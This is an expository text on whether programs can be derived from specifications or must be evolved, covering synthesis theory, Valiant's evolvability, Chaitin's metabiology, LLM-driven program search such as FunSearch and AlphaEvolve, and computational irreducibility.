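A program that controls a lift or a telephone exchange receives an endless stream of inputs and has to respond to each before it sees the next. In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked whether there is a general method for designing such programs. The specification is a logical formula about the entire input and output streams. The method has to produce a finite-state machine, a device with a fixed amount of memory, that satisfies the formula whatever the inputs are, or report that none exists.

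Suppose two computers share a printer, and a program decides in each round which of them may use it. The specification has two requirements:

- The two computers never have the printer at the same time.
- Every request is eventually granted.

A program that gives the printer to each computer in turn, forever, meets both requirements without reading the requests. An owner who doesn't want the program to give the printer to a computer that hasn't asked for it would have to add a third requirement.

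Some specifications are impossible for any program to meet, even though every input stream has a suitable output stream. For example, a specification might require the program to announce every request one round before it arrives. Someone could write out the right announcements for any stream of requests afterwards, but no program can produce them in time.

J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved Church's problem in 1969 for specifications in a logic that can describe moments in time, sets of moments and their order. They treated the problem as a game in which the environment chooses the inputs, the program chooses the outputs, and the program wins if the specification is met. They proved that one side always has a winning strategy that needs only finite memory, and that an algorithm can find it.

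The method is easiest to follow when the specification only requires that something bad never happens. It marks the bad states, then keeps marking states from which the environment can force a move to a marked one, until there are none left to mark. If the starting state is still unmarked, the program is "always move to an unmarked state". Requirements such as "every request is eventually granted" need more bookkeeping.

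If some program can meet a specification written in this logic, the method of Büchi and Landweber can in principle derive one that does. This includes any specification that an evolved program can meet. Turing's halting theorem does not rule this out, because the logic is too weak to describe arbitrary computations.

### The cost of synthesis

The method can be extremely slow. Engineers often write such specifications in linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977. It has operators for "always", "eventually", "next" and "until", so the printer's second requirement becomes "always, if there is a request, then eventually there is a grant". In 1989 Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed that synthesis from this logic takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

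The two exponentials have separate causes. A machine that checks a formula of length n must track which obligations are outstanding, and there can be about 2^n combinations of them. The machine can also guess how the future will go. The game needs a checker that does not guess, so the checker must track the set of all states the guessing machine could be in, and there are roughly 2^(2^n) such sets. When n is 10, that number has 309 digits.

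No algorithm can avoid the doubly exponential worst case. Unlike many results about hard problems, this lower bound has been proved without assuming an unproved conjecture. For some formulas, even the smallest correct program is doubly exponential in size.

Engineers rarely need the hardest formulas, however. In 2006 Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar described a restricted form of specification for which synthesis time grows only polynomially with the number of states in the game. A year later Roderick Bloem and colleagues used this approach to synthesise an arbiter for a bus that ARM had designed to connect the parts of a chip. The arbiter decides which part can use the bus, a problem much like sharing the printer.

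### Assembling programs from a library

*Viable Algorithmic Options for Creating and Adapting Emergent Software Systems* (Wareham and de Haan, 2022) analyses systems that assemble themselves from a library of existing components and rearrange themselves as conditions change. Each component provides certain functions and may need other components to provide functions for it. The specification is a finite list of inputs with their required outputs. The creation problem is to find a combination of components that meets the specification and scores best on some measure, such as having the fewest components. The adaptation problem is to find the best combination when given one that already works.

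Engineers have built a web server of this kind from a library of 30 components, and it seems to work well. But its learning algorithm relies on trying every combination of components. Ten slots with three possible components each allow 59,049 combinations, and a hundred such slots allow about 5 × 10^47.

With no restrictions on the components, no algorithm solves either problem for every input, however long it runs. A combination might never stop on one of the listed inputs, and there is no general way to detect this. Wareham and de Haan then considered only systems that run in polynomial time, so that checking a candidate is quick. They assumed several widely believed conjectures, including P ≠ NP, which implies that some problems have answers that are easy to check but no fast method for finding them. Under these assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm solves either problem exactly. Nor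 does any succeed in all but a few cases, or with high probability, or get arbitrarily close to the best score. (For adaptation, the proofs cover two measures, the number of components and the total length of the code.)

The results also apply to evolution, because they cover algorithms that succeed with high probability. A genetic algorithm is a randomised algorithm, so one that runs in polynomial time cannot reliably solve these problems.

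The problems stay hard if only the library's size or only the number of components in a system is kept small. Some combinations of restrictions make them tractable. Wareham and de Haan also found circumstantial evidence that adapting a system is easier than creating one. They did not conclude that such software is impossible, and hoped software engineers would suggest realistic restrictions under which the problems become easy.

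### Where the information in a program comes from

Synthesis from temporal logic can turn a few lines into an enormous program, but the enormous program contains hardly any more information. Suppose a fixed deterministic method M turns a specification S into a program p. Then "run M on S" is a complete description of p, so

length of the shortest description of p ≤ length of S + c

where c is a constant that depends on M and not on S. If the method also used examples or coin flips, their length has to be added to the right-hand side. Whatever else p contains must therefore have come from data or chance.

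A computer simulation of evolution is subject to the same bound. Its "random" changes usually come from a formula that starts from a number called a seed, so anyone with the software, fitness function, settings and seed can repeat the run and get the same program. The bound is not very informative for small programs. The evolved program for EQU in the Avida experiment had 60 instructions, or about 282 bits, which is far less than the code of Avida itself. The bound matters more for large programs. A language model can write thousands of lines in response to one sentence, but the constant c then includes the model's weights, which got most of their content from training data.

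The bound measures information, not effort. For example, "the alphabetically first sorting network for thirteen numbers with the fewest possible comparators" completely describes one network, but nobody knows which one.

The bound also applies only to the exact program p, and a shorter program may do the same job. Suppose S covers everything the users care about and at least one program provably meets it. A method could then search all possible proofs in order and print the first program proven to meet S. The shortest description of that program is at most the length of S plus a constant, so any further information in an evolved program is unnecessary for meeting S. If the users need that extra information, S left out part of what they wanted.

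### Sorting lists and recognising triangles

"Return the same items in order" is a complete specification for a sorting program. More formally, every item must appear in the output as often as in the input, and no item in the output may be larger than the one after it. A sorting program is correct if and only if its output always meets both conditions, no matter who or what produced the program.

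"Recognise a triangle" is shorter, but it leaves out most of what the program must do. Geometry defines a triangle as a perfect figure with three straight sides, but people also see triangles in three dots, in a wobbly sketch and in a road sign with one corner behind a tree. A program meant to agree with them needs information about how people see, which neither the phrase nor the geometric definition contains. An engineer can supply this information as thousands of labelled pictures, but then it comes from the data rather than the specification.

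In *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a 1948 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann discussed how far a description of behaviour can replace a description of a mechanism. He treated the basic elements of the nervous system as "black boxes" that respond in a definite way to a definite stimulus, and ignored their inner structure. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown in 1943 that a network of idealised neurons can produce any behaviour that someone can describe completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. Von Neumann accepted this but asked whether people could describe all of their own behaviour that way. Each attempt to list what counts as a triangle, for example, suggests further cases, and recognising triangles is only a tiny part of seeing that two things look alike. He conjectured that the simplest way to say what people count as visually alike might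 be to describe the mechanism itself, the connections in the visual part of the brain.

This is plausible, but it would be very hard to prove for any particular mechanism, because Chaitin's limit on proving that a program is the shortest for its output also holds for programs that respond to inputs. The conjecture would be easier to refute, since a single much simpler program that judged pictures as people do would disprove it. If the conjecture is true, engineers could still copy the mechanism, but they would not have derived it, which makes the mechanism a good candidate for intentional irreducibility.

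Von Neumann made a related point in lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949, which Arthur Burks edited as *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He said that it is easier to say what simple objects do than to make them, but that for complicated ones it can be harder. He connected this with Gödel's work. When Burks asked Gödel about it, Gödel suggested the relevant result was that a language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Turing machines with five states illustrate von Neumann's point. Anyone can write one down in a minute, but it took until 2024 to establish which of them halt.

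This second remark is weaker evidence against derivation than it may seem, because it concerns someone who has a mechanism and wants to know what it does. A designer starts with the desired behaviour and can choose a mechanism whose behaviour is easy to describe.

### Specifications that keep changing

Software engineers make the more practical objection that the specification of a useful program is never finished. In *Programs, Life Cycles, and Laws of Software Evolution*, Lehman (1980) reported that about 70 per cent of American spending on programs in 1977 went on maintenance, by which he meant every change after the first version, including improvements.

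He divided programs into three classes, and Expressions of Change's *Lehman's SPE-classfication* (2017) gives his examples:

- An S-program can be derived from a formal specification. One example is a program that places eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another.
- A P-program solves a problem that can be stated precisely, but only approximately. Chess is the example here.
- An E-program carries out a human or social activity and becomes part of the world it models. Examples are operating systems and software for trading stocks.

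A chess program that plays perfectly by examining every possible continuation is easy to derive from the rules, but no computer could finish the calculation. Designers therefore settle for a program that plays well, and they find out how well by letting it play. Lehman and Ramil (2001), in *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management*, later dropped this class of program because most of its members could be placed in one of the other two classes.

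E-programs are a more serious problem for derivation. In *Software Evolution* (2003), Lehman and Ramil pointed out that building, installing and using a system changes the activity it was built for. If a navigation program sends drivers down a quiet street, the street stops being quiet, and drivers may then want the program to do something different. A 2020 blog summary of Lehman's original article, *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution*, quotes his conclusion that such a program may be formally correct but useless, or may violate its specification and still satisfy its users.

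William Swartout and Robert Balzer argued in 1982 that specification and implementation are inevitably intertwined, even when the world stays the same. Their example was a machine in which packages slide down branching pipes and switches direct each one to its bin. The natural specification, that every package reaches the right bin, cannot always be met, because packages slide at unpredictable speeds and two are sometimes too close together for a switch to change between them. The specification therefore has to allow some misrouting and define what happens to a misrouted package. The engineers would not have known to ask about this until they had considered how the machine would work.

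This shows that people often discover what they want by building something. A designer could still derive the controller from the revised specification.

Abbott, in *Emergence Explained*, raised a different difficulty. He observed that formal specifications, from which people had hoped a machine could produce software, had turned out to be at least as hard to write as the code. He also used software as an example of emergence, which he defined broadly. A phenomenon is emergent if people can understand it without reference to what implements it, and if some underlying model does implement it. The sorted output of a sorting program is emergent in this sense, and people derive sorting programs all the time. So emergence, as Abbott defines it, doesn't prevent derivation, although the effort of writing the specification can.

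The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that the most important product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads. Someone with this theory can explain why each part of the program is the way it is and how the program should change when its requirements change. He described a group that took over another group's compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine instructions. The new group had the full text and documentation, but several of the extensions it proposed ignored facilities the compiler already had and would have spoiled the compiler's structure. The original group saw this at once and suggested simple alternatives. Naur concluded that documents cannot fully convey the theory, and that a program dies when the team that has the theory breaks up.

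An evolved program is dead from the start by Naur's standard, because nobody has ever had a theory of it. But Naur's argument is about maintaining and explaining programs. The people who wrote the compiler did design it, even if they could not write down everything they knew.

### Specifying part of the job

A designer often does not need a complete specification. According to *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution*, Lehman himself held that engineers can always keep dividing a P-program or E-program until every module can be written as an S-program. Lehman and Ramil described these modules as bricks for larger systems. Any property that a module's specification does not mention or imply is a "don't care", which the programmer may settle freely. Even correct modules do not guarantee a satisfactory system because, as Lehman and Ramil warned, they need to change once the system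 is in use and its surroundings change.

A system can also be proved to meet a partial specification when only part of it is derived. Nobody can say exactly what makes a chess move good, but the rules define which moves are legal. A designer could derive a program that checks legality and combine it with an evolved program that proposes moves. If the evolved program proposed an illegal move, the checker would substitute a legal one. The combined program would never break the rules, and the designer could prove this without understanding how the evolved part chooses its moves.

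The proof covers only legality, so the system might still play terribly. *How to Extend the Abstraction Refinement Model for Systems with Emergent Behavior* (2022) defines emergent behaviour in software as behaviour that appears because the specifications were incomplete. Derivation can exploit such gaps, as evolution is well known to do when a fitness function rewards the wrong thing. A synthesis algorithm could well return the program that shares the printer without reading any requests, because that program meets its specification.

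## Can evolution reach programs that deliberate design cannot?

Deriving a program requires a specification that someone can reason from, while evolving one requires only a score, so evolution might find programs that no designer could reach. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and an early figure in cybernetics, defended a similar idea in a 1952 paper on whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer.

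### Ashby's chess player

The introduction to *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, a chapter of Ashby's collected papers, summarises his argument that a machine can eventually show more design than its designer supplied if it can use information from its own experience. The additional design comes from the environment. For example, a chess machine might vary its way of playing at random and keep the variants that win. Ashby was replying to the usual argument that a machine does only what its designer built it to do, so it cannot show more design than the designer put in. The old argument that living things must have had a designer relies on the same premise.

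Ashby developed the idea in a 1956 paper, "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", which treats solving a problem as selecting an answer from a set of possibilities. Possibilities are easy to generate. He calculated that if someone read the left and right turns of colliding molecules as a binary code, every cubic centimetre of air would spell out a given equation of 13 symbols more than a hundred thousand times a second. The hard part is selection. Ashby answered the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select by arguing that selection can happen in two stages. Someone who decides which of two plumbers to call makes a one-bit selection, and a secretary who then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory makes a 15.6-bit selection.

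Ashby's own example of such a machine was the Homeostat, four connected electrical boxes, each with a needle. Whenever the needles were not stable at their central positions, the machine switched its internal settings until they were. Ashby supplied about 300,000 combinations of settings from a table of random numbers, without knowing which would work.

Ashby was right that people can build a machine that finds what they don't know. But the secretary's extra bits come from the telephone directory. This fits the bound on derived programs, under which anything in a program that isn't in its specification or the method must come from data or chance. A machine can also outplay its designers without variation and selection. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied mostly on rules people had written and on examining far more positions than any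 person could.

### Designers can run evolution too

Evolution inside a computer is a procedure that someone has to write. Any program it can reach is therefore also within reach of a designer who has the same computing resources and may use evolution as a tool. Nobody can rerun four billion years of life on Earth, but that is a limit on resources. It remains to be tested whether variation and selection sometimes need fewer resources than reasoning does.

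Ashby knew that searching might take too long. If an answer has a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values, it has 10^2000 possible combinations, far too many to try. If the searcher can judge each component separately, 100,000 trials are enough, or just over a day at one trial a second. Ashby expected many practical problems to fall between these extremes. He thought chess was unusually difficult because moving a rook by one square can abruptly change the value of a position.

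Evolution likewise does well when partial success raises a program's score, and badly when a nearly correct program scores no better than one that is far from correct.

### Valiant's model of evolution

Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, turned this observation into a mathematical theory of what can evolve with realistic resources. An organism, or a program, has to respond to n conditions, each of which is either on or off. For every combination of conditions there is a best response, yes or no, and the rule that gives all the best responses is the ideal function. The program's score is

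score = share of inputs it gets right − share of inputs it gets wrong

so a perfect program scores 1 and a program that guesses at random scores about 0. Each generation has four steps:

1. The current program produces a limited number of mutants. An unchanged copy also competes.
2. Each candidate runs on a random sample of inputs and gets an estimated score.
3. A mutant is beneficial if its score is higher than the current program's by at least a set margin, and neutral if it is neither beneficial nor worse by more than that margin.
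4. If there are beneficial mutants, one of them becomes the next program. Otherwise a neutral candidate does.

A class of ideal functions is evolvable if this process almost certainly reaches a near-perfect score for every function in the class, from any starting program. The numbers of mutants, tests and generations may grow only polynomially with n and the required accuracy. Selection depends only on a program's total score, not on which inputs it got wrong.

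For example, let the ideal function be "yes if conditions 1, 2 and 3 are all on", let all inputs be equally likely, and let a mutation add, remove or swap one condition. A run might go like this:

| Program answers yes if | Share of inputs wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (always) | 7/8 | −3/4 |
| 4 is on | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 is on | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 and 2 are on | 1/8 | 3/4 |
| 1, 2 and 3 are on | 0 | 1 |

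Condition 4 is not part of the ideal function, but adding it helps at first because it makes the program answer yes less often. A later mutation replaces it. Valiant proved that evolution can reach every function of this "all of these are on" type if the inputs are uniformly random. About n² mutants per generation are enough.

Vitaly Feldman later established exactly how strong Valiant's model is by comparing it with learning through correlational statistical queries. A learner limited to these queries never sees an example and can only propose a function and be told approximately how closely it correlates with the ideal one. Testing a mutant amounts to making such a query, so anything that can evolve in the model can also be learned this way. Feldman proved the converse by showing how to turn any efficient learner of this kind into a scheme of mutations.

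Evolution in this model is therefore a restricted form of learning. *Evolvability need not imply learnability* (2009) disputes this and discusses cases in which the two would differ. But Valiant has a short proof that evolvable functions are learnable, in which a learner with labelled examples scores the mutants on them and runs the evolutionary process step by step. Any disagreement must therefore come from defining one of the terms differently.

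### One line of code that cannot evolve

A parity function looks at some chosen subset S of the conditions and answers yes if an odd number of them are on. If each condition is recorded as 1 or 0, a programmer who knows S can write the function in one line of Python:

`return sum(x[i] for i in S) % 2`

Valiant proved that the class of all parity functions is not evolvable over uniformly random inputs, whatever mutations are available and however the programs represent the functions. For any two different parity functions, some condition belongs to only one of their subsets. Flipping that condition changes one function's answer but not the other's, so inputs come in pairs, with the functions agreeing on one member and disagreeing on the other. The two functions therefore agree on exactly half of all inputs. As a result, every wrong parity function scores 0, even one that has 49 of 50 conditions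 right.

Other kinds of program don't help much. The squares of any program's scores against all 2^n parity functions add up to exactly 1, so at most 10,000 of those scores can be further from zero than 0.01. With 100 conditions there are about 10^30 parity functions, so testing any one mutant almost never reveals anything about which parity function is the ideal one.

Reasoning from examples works much better. Suppose there are three conditions and S is unknown. The inputs 110 and 011 give yes, and 111 gives no. Inputs 110 and 111 differ only in condition 3, and their answers differ, so condition 3 belongs to S. Input 011 has conditions 2 and 3 on and gives yes, so condition 2 does not belong. Condition 1 must then belong, because 110 gives yes. With 100 conditions, 110 random examples determine S with probability above 99.9 per cent, and a computer finds it almost instantly by solving simultaneous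 equations.

Reasoning succeeds where evolution fails even for someone who has only examples, because adding up a total score discards the information about individual inputs. This comparison is fair, whereas the one with the programmer who wrote the one-line program may seem unfair because that programmer knew S. If evolution were also given S, it could start from the right program, and any single function is trivially evolvable in that sense. Valiant's result concerns the whole class with S unknown.

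John Koza, who established genetic programming (the evolution of program code) in the 1990s, did evolve programs that compute the parity of a small number of inputs. This doesn't contradict Valiant, because the ideal function in those experiments was fixed and there were few enough inputs to test every combination.

Changing the rewards can also make parity evolve. Suppose S has 50 of the 100 conditions, and the environment first rewards computing the parity of one of them, then of two, and so on. At each stage, one of at most 100 possible additions raises the score from 0 to 1, so about 5,000 tests are enough. But anyone who sets up those rewards on purpose already knows S. In nature, a helpful series of rewards would have to arise by accident. Valiant suggested that biological evolution works through a series of targets, each of which happens to be evolvable given the environment and what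 evolved before. In the Avida experiment, the researchers provided such a series by rewarding simpler logic operations as well as EQU.

Valiant considered parity an unnatural function for an organism to compute, and said his theory predicts that evolution does not depend on such functions. This is less reassuring for software, where parity checks are an ordinary way to detect errors in stored data.

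### Metabiology and its oracle

*To a Mathematical Theory of Evolution and Biological Creativity* (Chaitin, 2010) describes a very different model, part of a project Chaitin calls metabiology. The organism is a program that prints a whole number, and a larger number means higher fitness. A mutation is also a program, which takes the organism's text and returns a new text. Each extra bit in a mutation halves its probability. The new organism replaces the old one if it is fitter. The goal is BB(N), the largest number that a program of at most N bits can print. This number is closely related to the Busy Beaver values.

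Chaitin compared three ways of choosing mutations. Leaving out constants and smaller factors, his results are:

| Method | Mutations tried to reach about BB(N) | For N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 2^N | 10^301 |
| Random evolution | N² | 1,000,000 |
| "Intelligent design" | N | 1,000 |

The "intelligent designer" is Chaitin himself, who picks the mutations and applies them in a good order. Exhaustive search starts from scratch each time, whereas random evolution builds on its earlier successes.

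The proof uses a number called Ω, the sum of 2^(−l) over all programs that halt, where l is the program's length in bits and no program is the beginning of another. Anyone who knew the first N binary digits of Ω could work out which programs of up to N bits halt, and hence the largest number they print. Some organisms in Chaitin's model contain an estimate of Ω, and mutation k adds 1/2^k to it. If the new estimate is still below Ω, the mutated program halts, prints a larger number and survives. If not, it runs forever and selection discards it.

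Suppose Ω began 0.0110. Starting from zero, adding 1/2 would fail, adding 1/4 and then 1/8 would succeed, and adding 1/16 would fail. Those results give the first four digits. The designer tries the mutations in order, so each digit takes one step. In random evolution, mutation k turns up slightly less often than once in k tries, and the waits for the first N mutations add up to roughly N².

No computer could run this process, because it requires determining whether each mutated program halts. Chaitin acknowledged that his model needs an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer in general. He was comfortable using the oracle to compare the fitness of organisms, but called it "questionable" to use it to screen out mutations that never finish.

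BB(N) grows faster than any function that a program can compute, and evolution reaches it only because the oracle reveals digits of Ω, one per answer. A designer with the same oracle can reach it too, and Chaitin's own method takes fewer steps. This is a serious objection to using metabiology as evidence that evolution is creative in a way that machines and designers are not. Chaitin had not proved that random evolution must be slower, and listed this as an open problem. But even if the two were equally fast, evolution in his model would reach no number that design could not.

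### Yampolskiy's challenge

Theorems about idealised evolution do not show how well evolution works on real programming tasks. Yampolskiy (2018) reviewed the literature in *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* and concluded that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He counted a program as non-trivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it. "From scratch" meant not starting from an existing version, though the program could call existing libraries.

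One of Yampolskiy's examples was a 2017 preprint with "AI Programmer" in its title. The system it described took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi", and the program also contained stray characters with mismatched brackets. A program that printed "I love all humans" took 6,057,200 generations. Yampolskiy admitted that singling out one unreviewed preprint might be unfair, but he thought it was typical. He also cited a 2009 review in which John Woodward and Ruibin Bai found that evolved programs contained at most two nested loops.

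Yampolskiy's main explanation was that the space of working programs is very large and discrete, so there is often no path of small improvements to follow. He also thought computers were much too slow. One estimate he quoted puts the evolution of humans at about 10^50 operations, including copying DNA and making proteins, and the world's computers at about 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, the calculation would take about 3 × 10^22 years. He considered other explanations too, but he thought it very unlikely that thousands of researchers had all implemented evolution incorrectly, and he doubted that simulated environments were too simple.

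The estimate of computing power proves little about software, because evolving a useful program doesn't require repeating the history of life. EQU, for example, evolved in many small populations on ordinary computers. The argument about missing paths is stronger, and it is consistent with Valiant's theory, but its strength also depends on the programming language. A random change to ordinary source code often stops the program from running. Avida's designers avoided this by creating a language in which any sequence of instructions is a valid program.

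Yampolskiy's definition of "non-trivial" is also too loose. Juillé's sorting network for thirteen numbers seems to meet it, since the search started without a solution and few programmers could find a network with 45 comparators in an hour. Yampolskiy would probably call the network an optimisation, as he did the other results that researchers had described as competitive with human work. That distinction is reasonable, but it isn't part of his one-hour rule. His review does support the claim that, by 2018, evolution had been much better at improving compact designs than at writing the kind of software that programmers write every day.

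He challenged the field to prove him wrong. He also guessed that an artificial general intelligence could make evolved software possible by supplying an intelligent fitness function. Language models later changed the field, but mainly by supplying the mutations rather than the fitness function.

### Language models that propose the mutations

Google DeepMind announced FunSearch in December 2023. One of the problems it worked on was the cap set problem, which asks for the largest set of points in a certain grid with no three in a line. In eight dimensions, where each coordinate has three possible values, there are 6,561 points. Researchers wrote a program that goes through the points one at a time and adds each point that doesn't complete a line. The order of the points determines how large the set becomes, so they left one function to evolve, which gives each point a priority. The search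 then worked as follows:

1. The system started with a trivial priority function that treated all points alike.
2. It picked earlier versions of the function from a database, favouring those with high scores, and put them in a prompt in order of score.
3. A language model wrote a new version.
4. The system ran the new version and stored it with its score, or discarded it if it failed.
5. The database consisted of separate populations, or "islands". From time to time the system emptied the worst half of them and restarted each with a good program from another island.

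FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the largest known had been 496. The search used about a million samples from the language model.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies the same idea to whole files with hundreds of lines. Its users mark the parts of the code that may change and provide an evaluator that scores the results. Gemini models then propose edits, and their prompts can include earlier programs, instructions and feedback from the evaluator. A search may need only thousands of samples. Google DeepMind says one evolved rule for scheduling work in Google's data centres recovers on average 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources. AlphaEvolve also produced a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications.

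Later systems tried to get more from each attempt. In September 2025 the company Sakana AI released ShinkaEvolve, which needed only about 150 candidate programs to find a slightly better arrangement of 26 circles in a square than AlphaEvolve had. In January 2026 researchers at Stanford University, NVIDIA and elsewhere described TTT-Discover, which keeps training the language model on the problem while the search runs, so that the source of the mutations improves along with the programs. (The Darwin Gödel Machine applies a similar search to the code of the system that proposes the changes.)

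### Is this still evolution without design?

Systems that use a language model to propose changes to programs have variation, inheritance and selection, so they evolve programs by the definition that Lenski and colleagues took from Dennett. But the variation is no longer blind. A mutation in Avida replaces an instruction at random, while a language model has been trained on an enormous amount of code that people wrote, so many of the changes it proposes are sensible before anyone tests them.

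This also takes them outside Valiant's model. If a prompt shows which inputs a program got wrong, a language model can use that information in its next proposal, whereas Valiant's mutants are selected on total scores alone. Given labelled examples of a parity function, the language model could write a program that solves the resulting simultaneous equations, but it would be odd to credit evolution with that result.

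FunSearch and AlphaEvolve don't meet Yampolskiy's challenge as he worded it. FunSearch evolved one function inside a program that people had written, and AlphaEvolve starts from an initial version of the code. People also wrote the evaluator in both cases. A stricter sceptic could add that a language model trained on existing software never starts from scratch, although human programmers don't either.

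AlphaEvolve's results depend on both selection and the language model that proposes programs. Google DeepMind's researchers tested it on two mathematical problems and got worse results when they removed evolution, by giving the model the same initial program every time, and when they used only a smaller language model. Its success is therefore poor evidence that blind variation can reach what design cannot.

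It is harder to decide whether each step is justified in the sense that intentional irreducibility requires. A language model often generates a reason for its edit, but that reason may not be what produced the edit. A person who reads the edit may still see a good reason for it, in which case a designer could have taken that step.

The cap set of 512 points is easy to check, because any two points in the grid determine exactly one third point on their line, and there are only 130,816 pairs. The researchers studied the program that FunSearch had evolved and used what they learned to write an explicit construction of the set by hand. Mathematicians had not found the set before FunSearch did, but people could have designed it.

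## Can a designer skip the computation that evolution spent?

People worked out how to build the 512-point cap set by hand only after FunSearch had found it through a long search. A clever mathematician might have found the construction in an afternoon. Other results may have no shortcut, in which case anyone who wants them has to do about as much computing as evolution did. Two ideas from computer science help to tell these cases apart. Computational irreducibility concerns whether a process has a shortcut, and logical depth concerns how much computing it takes to produce a particular object.

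### Two rules for a row of cells

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, which all change at the same time. A cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each, so there are 256 rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram began running all of them on a computer in 1981.

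Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. Under rule 30, a cell becomes 1 if its left neighbour is 1 while the cell and its right neighbour are both 0, or if its left neighbour is 0 while at least one of the other two is 1. Both rules look equally simple. From a single 1 in a row of zeros, they produce:

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
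| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 adds the two neighbours and keeps only whether the sum is odd. Pascal's triangle grows in the same way, since each number in it is the sum of the two above. After t steps, the cell x places from the centre therefore has the value

C(t, (t + x)/2) mod 2

if t + x is even, and 0 otherwise. Here C(n, k) is the binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose k things from n, and "mod 2" means the remainder after division by 2. There is a quick test for whether C(n, k) is odd: write n and k in binary and check that n has a 1 wherever k does. For the cell 36 places from the centre after 100 steps, n is 100 (1100100 in binary) and k is 68 (1000100). The test succeeds, so the cell is 1. For the cell 40 places out, k is 70 (1000110), which has a 1 where 100 has a 0, so the cell is 0.

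Running rule 90 for a million steps takes about 10^12 updates, but the formula gives any one cell in the last row by comparing two numbers of at most 20 binary digits. The shortcut also works for other starting rows, because the effects of the starting cells add up.

Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for rule 30. In *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) sorted elementary automata by how long it takes to simulate n steps and how long it takes to get the nth row directly. For rule 90, simulation time grows like n², while the time to get the nth row directly grows like n. Simulating rules 30 and 110 also takes about n² updates, but they saw no reasonable way to get the nth row directly. Wolfram called processes without a shortcut "computationally irreducible" and conjectured that most processes are like this.

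### What has a proof and what does not

A version of Turing's halting argument proves that no method can predict every program's answer in less time than the program takes to run. The physicist Seth Lloyd used this result to explain why people feel free even if their decisions are mechanical.

Zwirn and Delahaye give a related result for universal machines, which can run any program given its text. Nobody can speed up such a machine by more than a factor of about the square of log n, because a larger speedup would make every program run faster on it, including some that provably have no faster version.

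These theorems are about all programs at once, like those of Turing and Rice, so they do not show that rule 30 in particular has no shortcut. *Explaining Emergence* (2023) still listed irreducibility as not yet rigorously demonstrated for rule 110 or for Langton's ant, a simple automaton in which a marker moves over a grid and changes the squares it visits.

Part of the difficulty is defining irreducibility precisely. Any single finite result has a trivial shortcut, a program that prints it, so irreducibility only makes sense for an endless series of results f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on that one program must compute. Cutting the number of steps by a constant factor can't count as a shortcut either, because by a standard theorem, a more elaborate machine can do almost any long computation in half as many steps, or a tenth.

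Zwirn and Delahaye call f irreducible if every program that computes f(n) for all n must, along the way, write down data from which some fixed second program can quickly recover f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n − 1). "Quickly" means in much less time than the best step-by-step computation spends on an average value. They did not want to require that every program pass through exactly the same states, because a program could get around this requirement by working with slightly altered states and correcting the last one.

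An irreducible function provably has no shortcut. Any program for it can be modified to pause and recover each earlier value when the data for that value appear. The modified program then computes the whole series step by step. The pauses add almost nothing to the total time, so the original program cannot be substantially faster than going step by step.

Zwirn and Delahaye leave open whether any particular function fits their definition, and suggest 2^n written in decimal digits, n!, the nth prime, and rules 30 and 110 as candidates. The first does not seem to fit. To get 2^1024, one can start with 2 and square ten times instead of doubling 1,023 times. With fast multiplication, the time to compute 2^n grows only slightly faster than n, while writing out every earlier power takes time proportional to n². By their theorem, 2^n is therefore reducible. Similar shortcuts exist for n!, and prime-counting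 methods can find the nth prime without listing all the earlier ones. So it is risky to conclude that a process is irreducible because no shortcut is obvious.

*Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) refines the definition and cites work by Reisinger and colleagues suggesting that irreducibility depends on how one represents a problem.

### Replaying a process in disguise

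Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, proposed a variant of irreducibility that ignores speed. A process has "computational sourcehood" if attempts to reproduce its outputs typically succeed only by simulating it almost exactly, step by step. As an example, they imagine scanning a cook and his flat to predict what he will make for breakfast. He chooses an omelette with maple syrup because it reminds him of his late wife. They ask whether a computer that predicted this correctly would have to contain some counterpart of that memory, even if it took years to finish. They conjecture that many processes have computational sourcehood.

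For evolution, this would mean that someone who reached an evolved program by an apparently different route had typically replayed its history in another form. But it is hard to define what counts as a replay. Krumm and Müller first tried requiring that a simple function be able to read the state of the original process from the state of the simulation. This requirement was too weak, because a clock that only counts steps would qualify as a simulation of any process. The function that reads the clock could do all the computation itself, even if its running time had to be proportional to the size of its input.

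It was also too strict. A computer could simulate a process faithfully but keep nearly all of its memory encrypted, so no simple function could read the state. Krumm and Müller suggest that the reading function should preserve structure, so that similar states of the original correspond to similar states of the simulation. They did not settle the conjecture.

### Logical depth

Irreducibility applies to an endless series, whereas a designer usually wants one program. Logical depth, which Charles Bennett described in 1988, applies to single objects. It is roughly the time a nearly shortest program takes to produce the object. More exactly, it is the running time of the fastest program that prints the object and is less than c bits longer than the shortest one, where c is a small fixed allowance. Without the allowance, a program one bit shorter and vastly slower could change the depth enormously.

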